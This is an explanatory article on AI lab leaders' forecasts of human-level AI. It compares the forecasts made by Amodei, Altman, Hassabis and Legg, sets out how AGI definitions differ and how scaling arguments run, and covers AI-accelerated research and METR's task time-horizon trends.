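# AI lab leaders' timelines to human-level AI: weighing the trend against the risk of a stall

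## What do the leaders of AI labs predict, and what do they mean?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for AI that matches people across the whole range of cognitive work. There is no universally accepted test for it. A handful of companies are trying to build it, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). People in the field call them frontier labs because they train the most capable models of the day. Several of their leaders have given dates or probabilities for the arrival of AGI, or something much like it, and the dates run from 2026 to the mid-2030s. The spread comes partly from real disagreement, but also from leaders forecasting different things and from news headlines that present a guess, a business target and a best-case date as the same sort of claim.

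### Basic concepts

The systems are mostly large language models, which are neural networks with a vast number of adjustable values that start out random. Developers train them in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in trillions of words of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, and its values are adjusted according to the score for each attempt so that whatever worked becomes more likely. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Patel in a February 2026 podcast interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that RL had begun with simple tasks such as mathematics competitions, had moved on to code and was now spreading to many other kinds of work. Labs have also steeply increased compute, the amount of computation that goes into training, testing or running a model. Amodei told Fridman in November 2024,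 in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, that one to eight graphics processors were enough for the language models of 2017, whereas training runs by then took tens of thousands.

A careful forecaster spreads probability over all the years in which AGI might arrive, rather than naming a single year, and reserves some for the possibility that it never does. The median of this probability distribution is the date by which she thinks AGI has an even chance of existing. Suppose she gives it a 20% chance of existing by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2029 and 80% by the end of 2036. Her median is 2029, but she also sees a 20% chance that AGI still won't exist at the start of 2037. The same forecast could produce headlines with dates nine years apart, because she could truthfully tell one interviewer that AGI may come as early as 2027, another that she expects it around 2029, and a third that she would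 be surprised not to see it by 2036.

Much of the probability on late dates comes from the chance of a stall, meaning any failure of the present trend to continue. Suppose the trend would reach human level in three years if it continued. In a slowdown, progress continues at a lower rate. If the rate halves after the first year, the remaining two years of progress take four, and the total wait is five years. In an interruption, progress stops for a time and then resumes, so a two-year stop also makes the wait five years. In a plateau, present methods stop improving somewhere below human level, and the wait lasts until somebody has a new idea. We can't predict when that will happen by extending the old trend.

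The lab leaders have themselves described a slowdown, an interruption and a plateau. In April 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that making models bigger still brought gains, though somewhat smaller ones than at the start, which would be a mild slowdown (The Decoder, *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*). Amodei told Patel that progress could be interrupted by an invasion of Taiwan in which missiles destroyed the chip factories. He also described a plateau to Fridman, in which models stop getting better for no reason anyone understands until researchers invent a new architecture, but said he had seen no evidence of this.

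### The forecasts

Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", by which he means AI that is better than top human experts in most fields, can work alone for long periods and can run in very many copies. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a data center". In November 2024 he told Fridman that anyone who eyeballs the rate of improvement will think "we'll get there by 2026 or 2027". He immediately qualified this extrapolation, saying there were still worlds where it does not happen in a hundred years, though fewer and fewer of them. Two months later, at Davos, he predicted AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" in two to three years, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

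Anthropic dropped the condition when it wrote to the White House in March 2025. It expected systems with "intellectual capabilities matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners" by late 2026 or early 2027. These systems would be able to navigate the interfaces available to a person doing digital work and to interface with the physical world. When Patel read him this forecast, Amodei said the description came from his 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. He said the date, 2026 or "maybe 2027", was a hunch that might be off by a year or two.

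Amodei gave his fullest set of numbers in the same conversation. He put 90% on powerful AI within ten years, though at another point he said "99%, 95%". He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three. Taken literally, an even chance of arrival within three years puts his median near the start of 2029, well after the 2026 or 2027 that people usually attribute to him. His written work is firmer in tone. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published a month earlier, Amodei (2026) called the passage that humanity is entering "both turbulent and inevitable".

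By the autumn of 2026 Amodei was talking less about when human-level AI would arrive and more about the pace of development. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (Ma, 2026) reported that both men thought something terrifying could happen within months, a warning about dangerous capabilities rather than a forecast of AGI. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), he treated the exponential growth as a sign "that we need to slow down". Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’* covered a video for investors, released by Anthropic on 10 November, in which he expected the major diseases to disappear in less than a decade. Two weeks later, Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain”* (2026) reported his concession that it may be necessary to limit recursive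 self-improvement, the process in which an AI designs its own successors. These remarks affect how to read his dates, which are estimates of when the technology could exist if nobody deliberately holds it back, as he now thinks somebody perhaps should.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made several kinds of claim. In September 2025 he told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no models able to do things that people cannot, as Fortune (2025) reported. A month later OpenAI announced an internal schedule, reported by the AI news site The Decoder, for building a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. In August 2026 Altman told *TIME* that OpenAI would have a system he would consider AGI by the end of the year. His head of research, Mark Chen, thought the company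 was about 80% of the way there. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general y por qué Sam Altman asegura* (2026) rightly pointed out that no scale exists for measuring such a percentage. In December, on stage with the head of Amazon's cloud business, Altman said that progress had accelerated sharply in 2026 and that he expected it to accelerate again in 2027. According to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026), he called OpenAI's next class of models the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe.

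Hassabis has changed his prediction more than anyone else, first to later dates and then to earlier ones. He co-founded DeepMind and led it until August 2026, when, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), he became chief scientist of the parent company Alphabet and chair of DeepMind's board. In January 2025 he told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that AGI was probably three to five years away. By June he put the chance at perhaps 50% within five to ten years, in an interview reported in Yeniçağ's *Nobel ödüllü Google Deepmind CEO'su Demis Hassabis'ten kritik yapay genel zeka öngörüsü*. He was still saying five to ten years in December 2025. In October 2026 he told *The Wall Street Journal*'s magazine that AGI was two to three years away, and added "I'm updating nearer and nearer". Tom's Guide's *Google's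 AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports most of these estimates.

The movement looks less dramatic in calendar years. His January 2025 forecast was for 2028–2030, later ones moved to 2030–2036, and the latest is for 2028 or 2029. The latest forecast, which the press reported in October as a striking acceleration, is close to the one he made 21 months earlier.

His co-founder Shane Legg has hardly changed his prediction. In March 2024, he stood by his earlier estimate of a 50-50 chance of AGI by 2028 (ITPro Today, *DeepMind Co-founder*, 2024). He has since said that this probability is for what he calls minimal AGI, an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI, which could do everything human minds can, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies, would follow three to six years later, he said in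 an interview (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*). In September 2026, he was still "comfortable" with 50% for minimal AGI by 2028 (CNA, *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*).

Legg's figure is the only plain median in the collection, though his "by 2028" could mean the start or the end of that year. Amodei called his short range a hunch. OpenAI's March 2028 is a target the company is organising itself to meet, with no probability attached. Altman's 2030 is a late bound. He would be surprised if his prediction had not come true by then, so his median could be several years earlier. The "by 2028" in the Tom's Guide headline is the earliest date in a window that extends into 2029.

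With the calendar years counted forward from each statement, the main forecasts are these:

| Said in | Speaker | Forecast | The goal, in the speaker's terms | Kind of claim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2024 | Amodei | 2026 or 2027 | Powerful AI | Extrapolation, if the curves continue | Fridman |
| Jan 2025 | Hassabis | 3–5 years (2028–2030) | All the cognitive capabilities humans have | Rough range | Kantrowitz |
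| Jan 2025 | Amodei | 2–3 years (2027–2028) | Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | Rough range | Free Press Journal |
| Mar 2025 | Anthropic | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Nobel-level intellect, able to use digital interfaces | Company expectation; Amodei later called a similar date a hunch | Patel |
| Sept 2025 | Altman | By 2030 | Models that do things people cannot | Late bound | Fortune |
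| Oct 2025 | OpenAI | March 2028 | Autonomous AI researcher | Target | The Decoder |
| Dec 2025 | Hassabis | 5–10 years (2030–2035) | As in January 2025 | Rough range | Tom's Guide |
| Feb 2026 | Amodei | 90% within 10 years; 50/50 for 1–3 years (2027–2029) | Powerful AI | Stated probability; hunch | Patel |
| Aug 2026 | Altman | By the end of 2026 | A system he would consider AGI | Expectation about his own product | Infobae |
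| Sept 2026 | Legg | 50% by 2028 | Minimal AGI | Median | CNA |
| Oct 2026 | Hassabis | 2–3 years (2028–2029) | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Rough range | Tom's Guide |

### How far definitions explain the differences

Hassabis's definition is very demanding. At Davos in January 2026 he asked for a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, "and I mean all". It would have to come up with a conjecture in mathematics, not just solve an open problem, or invent a genre of art as Picasso did. He also required physical skill. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, quotes the answer at length and endorses the definition. Hassabis has also proposed an experiment, the Einstein test. In Free Press Journal's version, a model is trained only on what people knew up to 1911 to see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein reached in 1915. Exame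 gives a cutoff of 1901, with the discoveries of 1905 as the goal. Both versions require the model to produce a theory that its training data did not contain.

Legg's minimal AGI does not require discovering a law of physics, since most people never do. At the start of 2026, this difference in definition explained nearly all of the apparent gap of several years between the two founders' forecasts. At Davos, Hassabis predicted AGI in five to ten years, or 2031–2036. Legg's even chance of minimal AGI by 2028, plus three to six years, put full AGI, the comparable goal, at about 2031–2034.

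By October that reconciliation no longer worked. Hassabis was now predicting a system with the full range of human abilities by 2028 or 2029, at least two years before the date Legg's figures imply for the same system. The October reports don't mention the physical skills Hassabis required at Davos. If he has dropped them from his definition, that could explain some of the shift, but the rest must be a change of mind. In January he had told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI would probably need one or two more big innovations, in areas such as continual learning and memory. By late spring, Marcus noted, he was already predicting "2030 plus or minus a year".

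The definitions also differ in breadth, so a system could qualify as powerful AI without qualifying as minimal AGI. Legg's minimal AGI needs only typical human ability, but his proposed test requires it on all the typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people with full access to the system's inner details must then search for weak points for months and find none. Powerful AI has to beat the best experts, but only in most fields, and Amodei conceded to Patel that present methods might leave gaps. A model that designs new drugs but fails an easy puzzle in unfamiliar wording could therefore meet Amodei's definition and not Legg's. Hassabis already sees this unevenness in current systems, which he calls "jagged intelligences" because they are superb at some things but can fail at elementary ones when the wording of a question changes.

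OpenAI defines AGI differently, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition is based on jobs rather than abilities, so a system could meet it without being good at physics or painting. The automated researcher planned for March 2028 is a narrower goal because it covers only one occupation. It matters because it might change the pace of everything else, but building it on time would not show that AGI had arrived under any of these definitions.

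### Claims that AGI has already arrived

Several executives have said that AGI or the singularity is already here. In July 2026 Altman claimed that the singularity had arrived, as ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported. The word traditionally means the point at which machines drive progress faster than people can follow. A month later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said on an earnings call that AGI was already here "for many tasks". According to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), he pointed to a perfect score by Nvidia's agent system, AVO, on ARC-AGI-3, which tests agents on unfamiliar games without telling them the rules or the goal. AVO ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.16%. Nvidia did not change the model. It added a memory that persists when the model's working text fills up,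 and a supervisor program that redirects the agent when it repeats itself without making progress.

François Chollet, who created the test, objected within hours that scoring 100% on the public demonstration games is not the same as scoring 100% on the benchmark. Huang's claim doesn't meet any of the definitions above, because it refers to "many" tasks and they all require most or all tasks.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the strongest claim in September, when the company released its model Astra. He thought people would later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model, and he found it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, a report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva, lists OpenAI's evidence: work on old mathematical problems, tax returns, scenes for computer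 games, and a job search that took under three minutes and would take a person five hours. These tasks are impressive, but they fall far short of showing that Astra outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which is OpenAI's own standard. Days earlier, Altman had called AGI "at best" a "very poorly defined term" and said he had been about to call it an irrelevant marketing term.

The other labs have not accepted this claim. Legg said in September that it was premature to declare AGI achieved, and the CNA report notes that he said so despite recent claims from Nvidia and OpenAI. In January, Hassabis complained that people were turning AGI into a marketing term and said the systems of that time were "nowhere near" it. Amodei told Patel in February that he did not believe "we're basically at AGI", arguing that if a country of geniuses existed in a data center, everyone in Washington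 would know. Hassabis and Amodei made these remarks before Astra, so they were not judging it. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the labs, goes further and expects no AGI this decade. As late as December, TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* noted that many chief executives had suggested AGI was already here, and said the talk might be premature.

OpenAI has begun to look for a benchmark that does not depend on the word. On 30 November it proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, with thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. The company regards perplexity as its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own progress on it, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

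## Why do they expect human-level AI within a few years?

Amodei gives his reasons in pieces, mostly in long podcast interviews. Put together, they make an argument with five premises:

1. Language models went from the level of a high-school student to that of an undergraduate, and then to the beginnings of PhD level, in about a year each.
2. The scaling hypothesis explains this rise. It holds that more compute, data and training time, under a suitable objective, are enough to keep raising capability.
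3. Reinforcement learning now brings the same steady gains that pre-training brought before it.
4. Nobody knows of a ceiling below human level.
5. Convincing reasons for progress to stop are running out.

Amodei concludes from these five premises that models will probably pass the best human professionals within a few years. The date comes from the first premise, the only one that gives a rate of improvement. The other four are reasons to expect that rate to continue. Amodei told Fridman that eyeballing the rate was "totally unscientific", that he did not fully believe the straight-line extrapolation (extending a past trend at its past rate), and that he thought a mild delay was the most likely outcome.

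### Why bigger models get better

School levels are a crude measure of AI progress. In November 2024 Amodei said models were "starting to get to PhD level". Fifteen months later he told Patel that they were "beginning to do PhD and professional stuff" and had gone beyond that in code. Taken at face value, this means the move to PhD level has lasted more than a year and isn't finished. A more charitable reading is that school levels stop being useful near the top, because a model's abilities don't rise together in the way a student's roughly do. Amodei had noticed this by 2023, when he told Patel in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* that intelligence "isn't a spectrum". He said models might already be superhuman at writing a page without the letter E, yet made dumb mistakes in simple proofs.

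A fixed test gives better evidence. In SWE-bench, a model must fix real reported bugs, and each fix must pass the software project's own tests. The best score rose from 3 or 4% to about 50% in ten months of 2024, and Amodei guessed that it would reach 90% in roughly another year. By June 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models had come close to the maximum, two years after scoring in the low single digits. Anthropic also cites the length of software tasks that models can finish, which doubles about every four months. This is good evidence of fast progress in programming, where tests can show at once whether the code works, but weaker evidence about other professions.

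Amodei came to the scaling hypothesis by accident. In late 2014, new to the field, he joined a speech recognition project at the Chinese company Baidu and tried the simplest experiments he could think of: more layers in the network, more data and longer training. The system got better each time. He assumed this was peculiar to speech until 2017, when OpenAI's early language model GPT-1 convinced him that it also held for language, where there were trillions of words to train on. He then wrote an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", in which he argued that clever techniques matter much less than seven basic factors. He recalled them for Patel in 2026. The first five are raw compute, the quantity of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, and an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting the next word or reaching a goal for a reward.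 The last two, normalisation and conditioning, are numerical precautions that keep a large training run stable. He told Fridman that the main ingredients have to grow together, as in a chemical reaction that stops when one reagent runs out.

It is much less clear why this should work. Amodei suggests that language contains a few very common patterns and a long tail of increasingly rare ones. A small network learns that sentences need verbs, a larger one learns which verbs make sense, and an even larger one can write a coherent paragraph. If the patterns become rarer gradually, with no point where they suddenly run out, networks should also improve gradually as they grow.

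Some arithmetic shows how this could produce the curves researchers see. Suppose the most common pattern improves the model by one unit, the tenth most common by a tenth of a unit, the hundredth by a hundredth, and so on. The first ten patterns then add about 2.9 units in total, the next ninety add 2.3, and the nine hundred after those add another 2.3. Each further improvement of about the same size therefore requires a network that can hold ten times as many patterns, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

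Amodei called his picture "pure speculation" when he described it to Fridman, and in 2023 he told Patel that "we still don't know" why scaling works so smoothly. He also said in 2023 that researchers can predict a model's average error at guessing the next word, sometimes to several significant figures. They can't predict when it will learn arithmetic or start to write code, just as a meteorologist knows the average rainfall for April but not whether it will rain on the 14th. This limit matters more for timelines, because researchers can't use a scaling law to work out how low the error must fall before a model can run a laboratory. Amodei makes a rough estimate from the school levels instead.

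Amodei extends the hypothesis to reinforcement learning (RL), the newer stage of training. Patel objected in 2026 that nobody had published a scaling law for RL. Amodei replied that other companies had published results for mathematics contests in which each doubling of training adds about the same number of points to the score, and that Anthropic sees the same pattern across a wide variety of tasks. Outsiders can check the contest results but not his claim about Anthropic's.

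Amodei also expects skills learned through RL to spread to tasks outside the training, as happened with language models between GPT-1 and GPT-2. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction, and getting better at fiction did little for its grasp of other text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sweep of the internet and began to generalise. RL also started with a narrow set of tasks and is now broadening. Amodei is still unsure about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He says models already generalise a good deal from checkable tasks to these, but he sees about a 5% chance that they won't generalise fully within ten years. That is half of the 10% or so chance he gives of his ten-year forecast being wrong.

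Amodei told Fridman he had a "strong instinct" that there is no ceiling below human level, because humans manage to understand these patterns. Human brains show that some physical system can reach human level, but not that a larger version of today's networks can, and Amodei's wording allowed for new training methods. He made a better argument to Patel in 2023, when he said that the things models couldn't do no longer seemed different in kind from the things they could.

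### Are the reasons for a stop running out?

The claim that obstacles are disappearing matters most, because the other premises mostly describe what has already happened or what is possible in principle. Amodei told Fridman that "we are rapidly running out of truly convincing blockers", and that there had been many more in 2020. One argument, which he associates with the linguist Noam Chomsky, was that a model could learn syntax but not meaning. Then people said it could produce a sensible sentence but not a sensible paragraph. Later they said it couldn't reason or program, or that the data would run out. Each time, by his account, researchers found a way around the problem or scaling itself removed it. He also said that we have "nothing but inductive inference" as grounds for expecting the next two years to resemble the last ten.

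One problem with this induction is that labs tend to solve the easiest problems first. Models have improved fastest at mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer. Judging which questions are worth asking may remain unsolved because it is harder. In that case, a long run of successes on easier problems is weak evidence that labs will solve the next one.

The list also includes only the obstacles that somebody has thought of. Suppose a forecaster gives each of four known obstacles an independent 5% chance of stopping progress, and gives unforeseen causes a further 10%. Her estimate of the chance that progress continues is then about 73%. If researchers rule out three of the four obstacles, it rises to about 86%, and ruling out the last raises it to 90%. It can't go higher unless she also finds a reason to worry less about unforeseen causes. Anthropic accepted this point in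 June 2026, when it wrote that "we may not be anticipating some other barrier to progress", though it thought a stall unlikely because no capability it can measure has yet departed from the trend.

Amodei's record suggests that nobody is very good at predicting what comes next. In 2020, after GPT-3, he thought that models had perhaps already captured the essence of language, and wondered whether adding RL would be more efficient than making them bigger. But making them bigger kept working. He told Patel in 2023 that his theoretical pictures had been wrong about most things. The continued gains were good news for the labs, but bad news, such as a stall, would have been just as hard to foresee.

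It is also unclear what counts as a way around an obstacle. In the same interview, Amodei said that if next-word prediction stopped working, labs would have to turn to some kind of RL, which would slow them down because somebody has to design the reward. RL has since become a main stage of training. Amodei treats this as part of the same scaling hypothesis, since his 2017 document allowed for either objective, and he says that pre-training still brings gains. A sceptic could call RL a new method that scaling turned out to need. The scaling hypothesis is hard to disprove if every successful fix counts as evidence for it.

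Even so, the record deserves a good deal of weight. Critics named specific things that models would never do, and some thought the barrier was fundamental, but models then did many of those things. Amodei says that when he first heard the objections he assumed the experts were right and he was wrong, so he did not simply choose weak opponents. The record also includes problems that nobody predicted. Progress sometimes seemed to level off because of numerical instability in training, then resumed once somebody found the fault. If unforeseen problems that could end progress were common, the enormous growth in training since 2017 would probably have run into one. This is a fair reason to expect another two or three years of progress on the kinds of task where models are already improving. But human-level AI also requires success at tasks where models have barely begun to make progress, and the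 record is much weaker evidence that they will achieve it.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Amodei also thinks that AI will increasingly do the research that people do now. In a conversation at Davos in January 2026, which the World Economic Forum released as a podcast, he said he had always imagined that models would become good at coding and AI research, and that each generation would then help produce the next, faster each time. He thought models might be 6 to 12 months from doing most or all of what software engineers do from start to finish. But he said AI can't necessarily speed up some parts of this process, such as chip manufacturing and the time training runs take.

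AI is doing more of the work of building AI. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reported that Claude "leads" 26% of that work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is the fourth level above zero on a scale that the research group Epoch AI devised, and it means the AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a human supervises. Claude leads or collaborates closely in more than 90% of the work, but Anthropic found no area in which it is fully autonomous. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. However, the figures measure who does the work, and Claude could lead a quarter of it without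 research and development as a whole getting much faster.

OpenAI claims similar progress. In September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had met its target of a "research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, with people still directing the work. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, drew attention to an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher there spent close to nothing on coding agents in February and about $600 a day by late August. Researchers presumably find the agents useful, but the chart doesn't show how much more research the company got for the money.

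Estimates of the actual speed-up are lower and less certain. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that coding models made the whole process perhaps 15–20% faster, up from about 5% six months earlier. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with the company's best model as without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer now merges eight times as much code a day as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. By August the company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

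A fourfold gain for individuals and a less than twofold gain overall can both be right. If AI makes two-thirds of the work four times as fast and doesn't speed up the rest, the whole job takes half as long. Even if AI did those two-thirds instantly, the job would still take a third as long. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has run into it because its people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

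The poll may also be wrong. Patel reminded Amodei of an experiment in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but were about 20% less productive. Amodei answered that Anthropic is under too much commercial pressure to fool itself. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, is less confident about such surveys. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside assessment of an Anthropic risk report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. But the review also criticises Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI does all of it.

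*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines how strong the loop would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without growth in staff or computing power. In its model, better algorithms make AI models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of each link is the percentage change that a 1% change in one quantity causes in the next. If the product of the three strengths is above one, each improvement leads to a proportionally larger one, and progress accelerates. If it is below one, AI still helps, but the acceleration fades unless people keep adding staff and chips.

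They could estimate two of the three links. Algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, and the inputs to research also roughly triple, so the link from effort to algorithms has a strength of about 1. The link from algorithms to capability is about 6.5, with capability measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the product of the three links to exceed one, the remaining link must be stronger than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

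The actual figure is probably lower. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Anthropic model of February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If productivity has risen fourfold since then, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point raised it by about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that AI is not yet making its own progress accelerate.

That conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three. With that figure the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and 9% would be enough. But the 9% assumes that the staff's fourfold estimate is right. If the gain is only twofold, it comes to a little over 4% per point, which is below even the 7% threshold. The loop looks self-sustaining only with generous values for both numbers, and Anthropic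 judged in August that the gain had not reached twofold.

Gains in capability also probably speed up research more than they used to. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a research note for METR (2026), two of them called the calculation "very loose" and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. But a shortage of computing power for experiments could hold up progress, or the easy improvements could run out. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Many observers think that agents are finding only the easy improvements, the low-hanging fruit. The technology writer Ramez Naam is more doubtful. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he interprets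 OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

Amodei's timeline doesn't need a self-sustaining loop. If AI makes research 20% faster, three years of progress take two and a half. But the measured trend already includes whatever help AI has given, so a forecaster who extends it should expect an earlier date only if that help increases. The loop also doesn't independently protect against a stall, because it strengthens only while models keep improving. If models stopped improving, their help to researchers would stop growing too, unless they were already good enough to find the missing idea.

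### Where Hassabis disagrees

Hassabis shared the stage with Amodei at Davos and agreed with much of this. He could see the self-improvement loop working in coding and mathematics, but he had doubts about other fields. A chemist may not know whether a new compound behaves as predicted until somebody makes and tests it, and faster programming doesn't remove that wait. Since his definition of AGI includes robotics, the loop would also have to involve physical hardware, which could slow it down. He also thought that models still lacked the highest kind of scientific creativity, the ability to come up with the question or theory in the first place. He expected AI to develop it eventually, though it might need one or two missing ingredients.

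Anthropic has mixed evidence on the creative part. The company took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed Claude everything up to that moment, and asked what it would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whose next step was better. The best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. But the human had chosen badly in all of these cases, and in another 127 where the human's choice was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

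In another experiment, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on the open AI safety problem of how a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

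Anthropic responds to doubts like Hassabis's by arguing that great ideas are rare in AI anyway. It says most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is already good at this. If people only have to choose the direction, each of them can oversee far more work. The argument is persuasive for AI research, where an experiment is a piece of code and a computer can usually score the result, but it is a weaker answer to Hassabis's doubts about physics and chemistry.

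Amodei said at Davos that his difference with Hassabis over timelines "ultimately comes down to how fast you close the loop on coding". Hassabis was also worried about messier fields, where nobody can check an answer quickly. He said that closing the loop there might require AGI itself. If so, the loop in those fields could not produce AGI, and somebody would have to find the missing ingredients first.

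## What dates do the measured trends give if they continue?

Amodei eyeballed the rate of progress, but METR, a non-profit, has measured one by charting the length of tasks that models can finish. Forecasters rely heavily on its chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called the benchmark behind the chart the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI. If the recent trend continues, by about the middle of 2028 models will be able to complete software projects that would take a skilled person a year. It is much less clear whether such models would have reached human level.

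### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) proposed measuring a model's time horizon, which is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them. When models succeed, they are usually several times faster than people.

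METR measures how long a task takes by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt it, then averaging the times of those who succeed. The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. Each model then attempts each task several times, and a program checks whether each attempt passes.

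METR next fits a curve to each model's results. If a task takes a person t hours, the model's estimated chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the model's horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half whatever the value of β.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon of any model METR had tested by March 2026. METR's figures give it an h of 12 hours and imply a β of about 0.6. The curve therefore gives it an 80% chance of success on a task that takes a person 70 minutes, 50% on a 12-hour task and 30% on a 48-hour task. METR also publishes the 80% point, which is more useful to anyone who has to rely on the result.

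The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and the odds on a particular task can be very different. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, it found that the model always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How fast the horizon has grown

The first four values below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-tested older models on a larger set of tasks. The value for Opus 4.6 comes from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The last value comes from a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays it from the news site The Information.

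| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week (40 hours) |

Forecasters quote several doubling times for this growth. The longest, about seven months (196 days), covers 2019 to 2025 and uses METR's older scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not re-test. The doubling time is 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. All three figures come from the same January 2026 data, which end with Opus 4.5. Later estimates are mostly around four months, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update.

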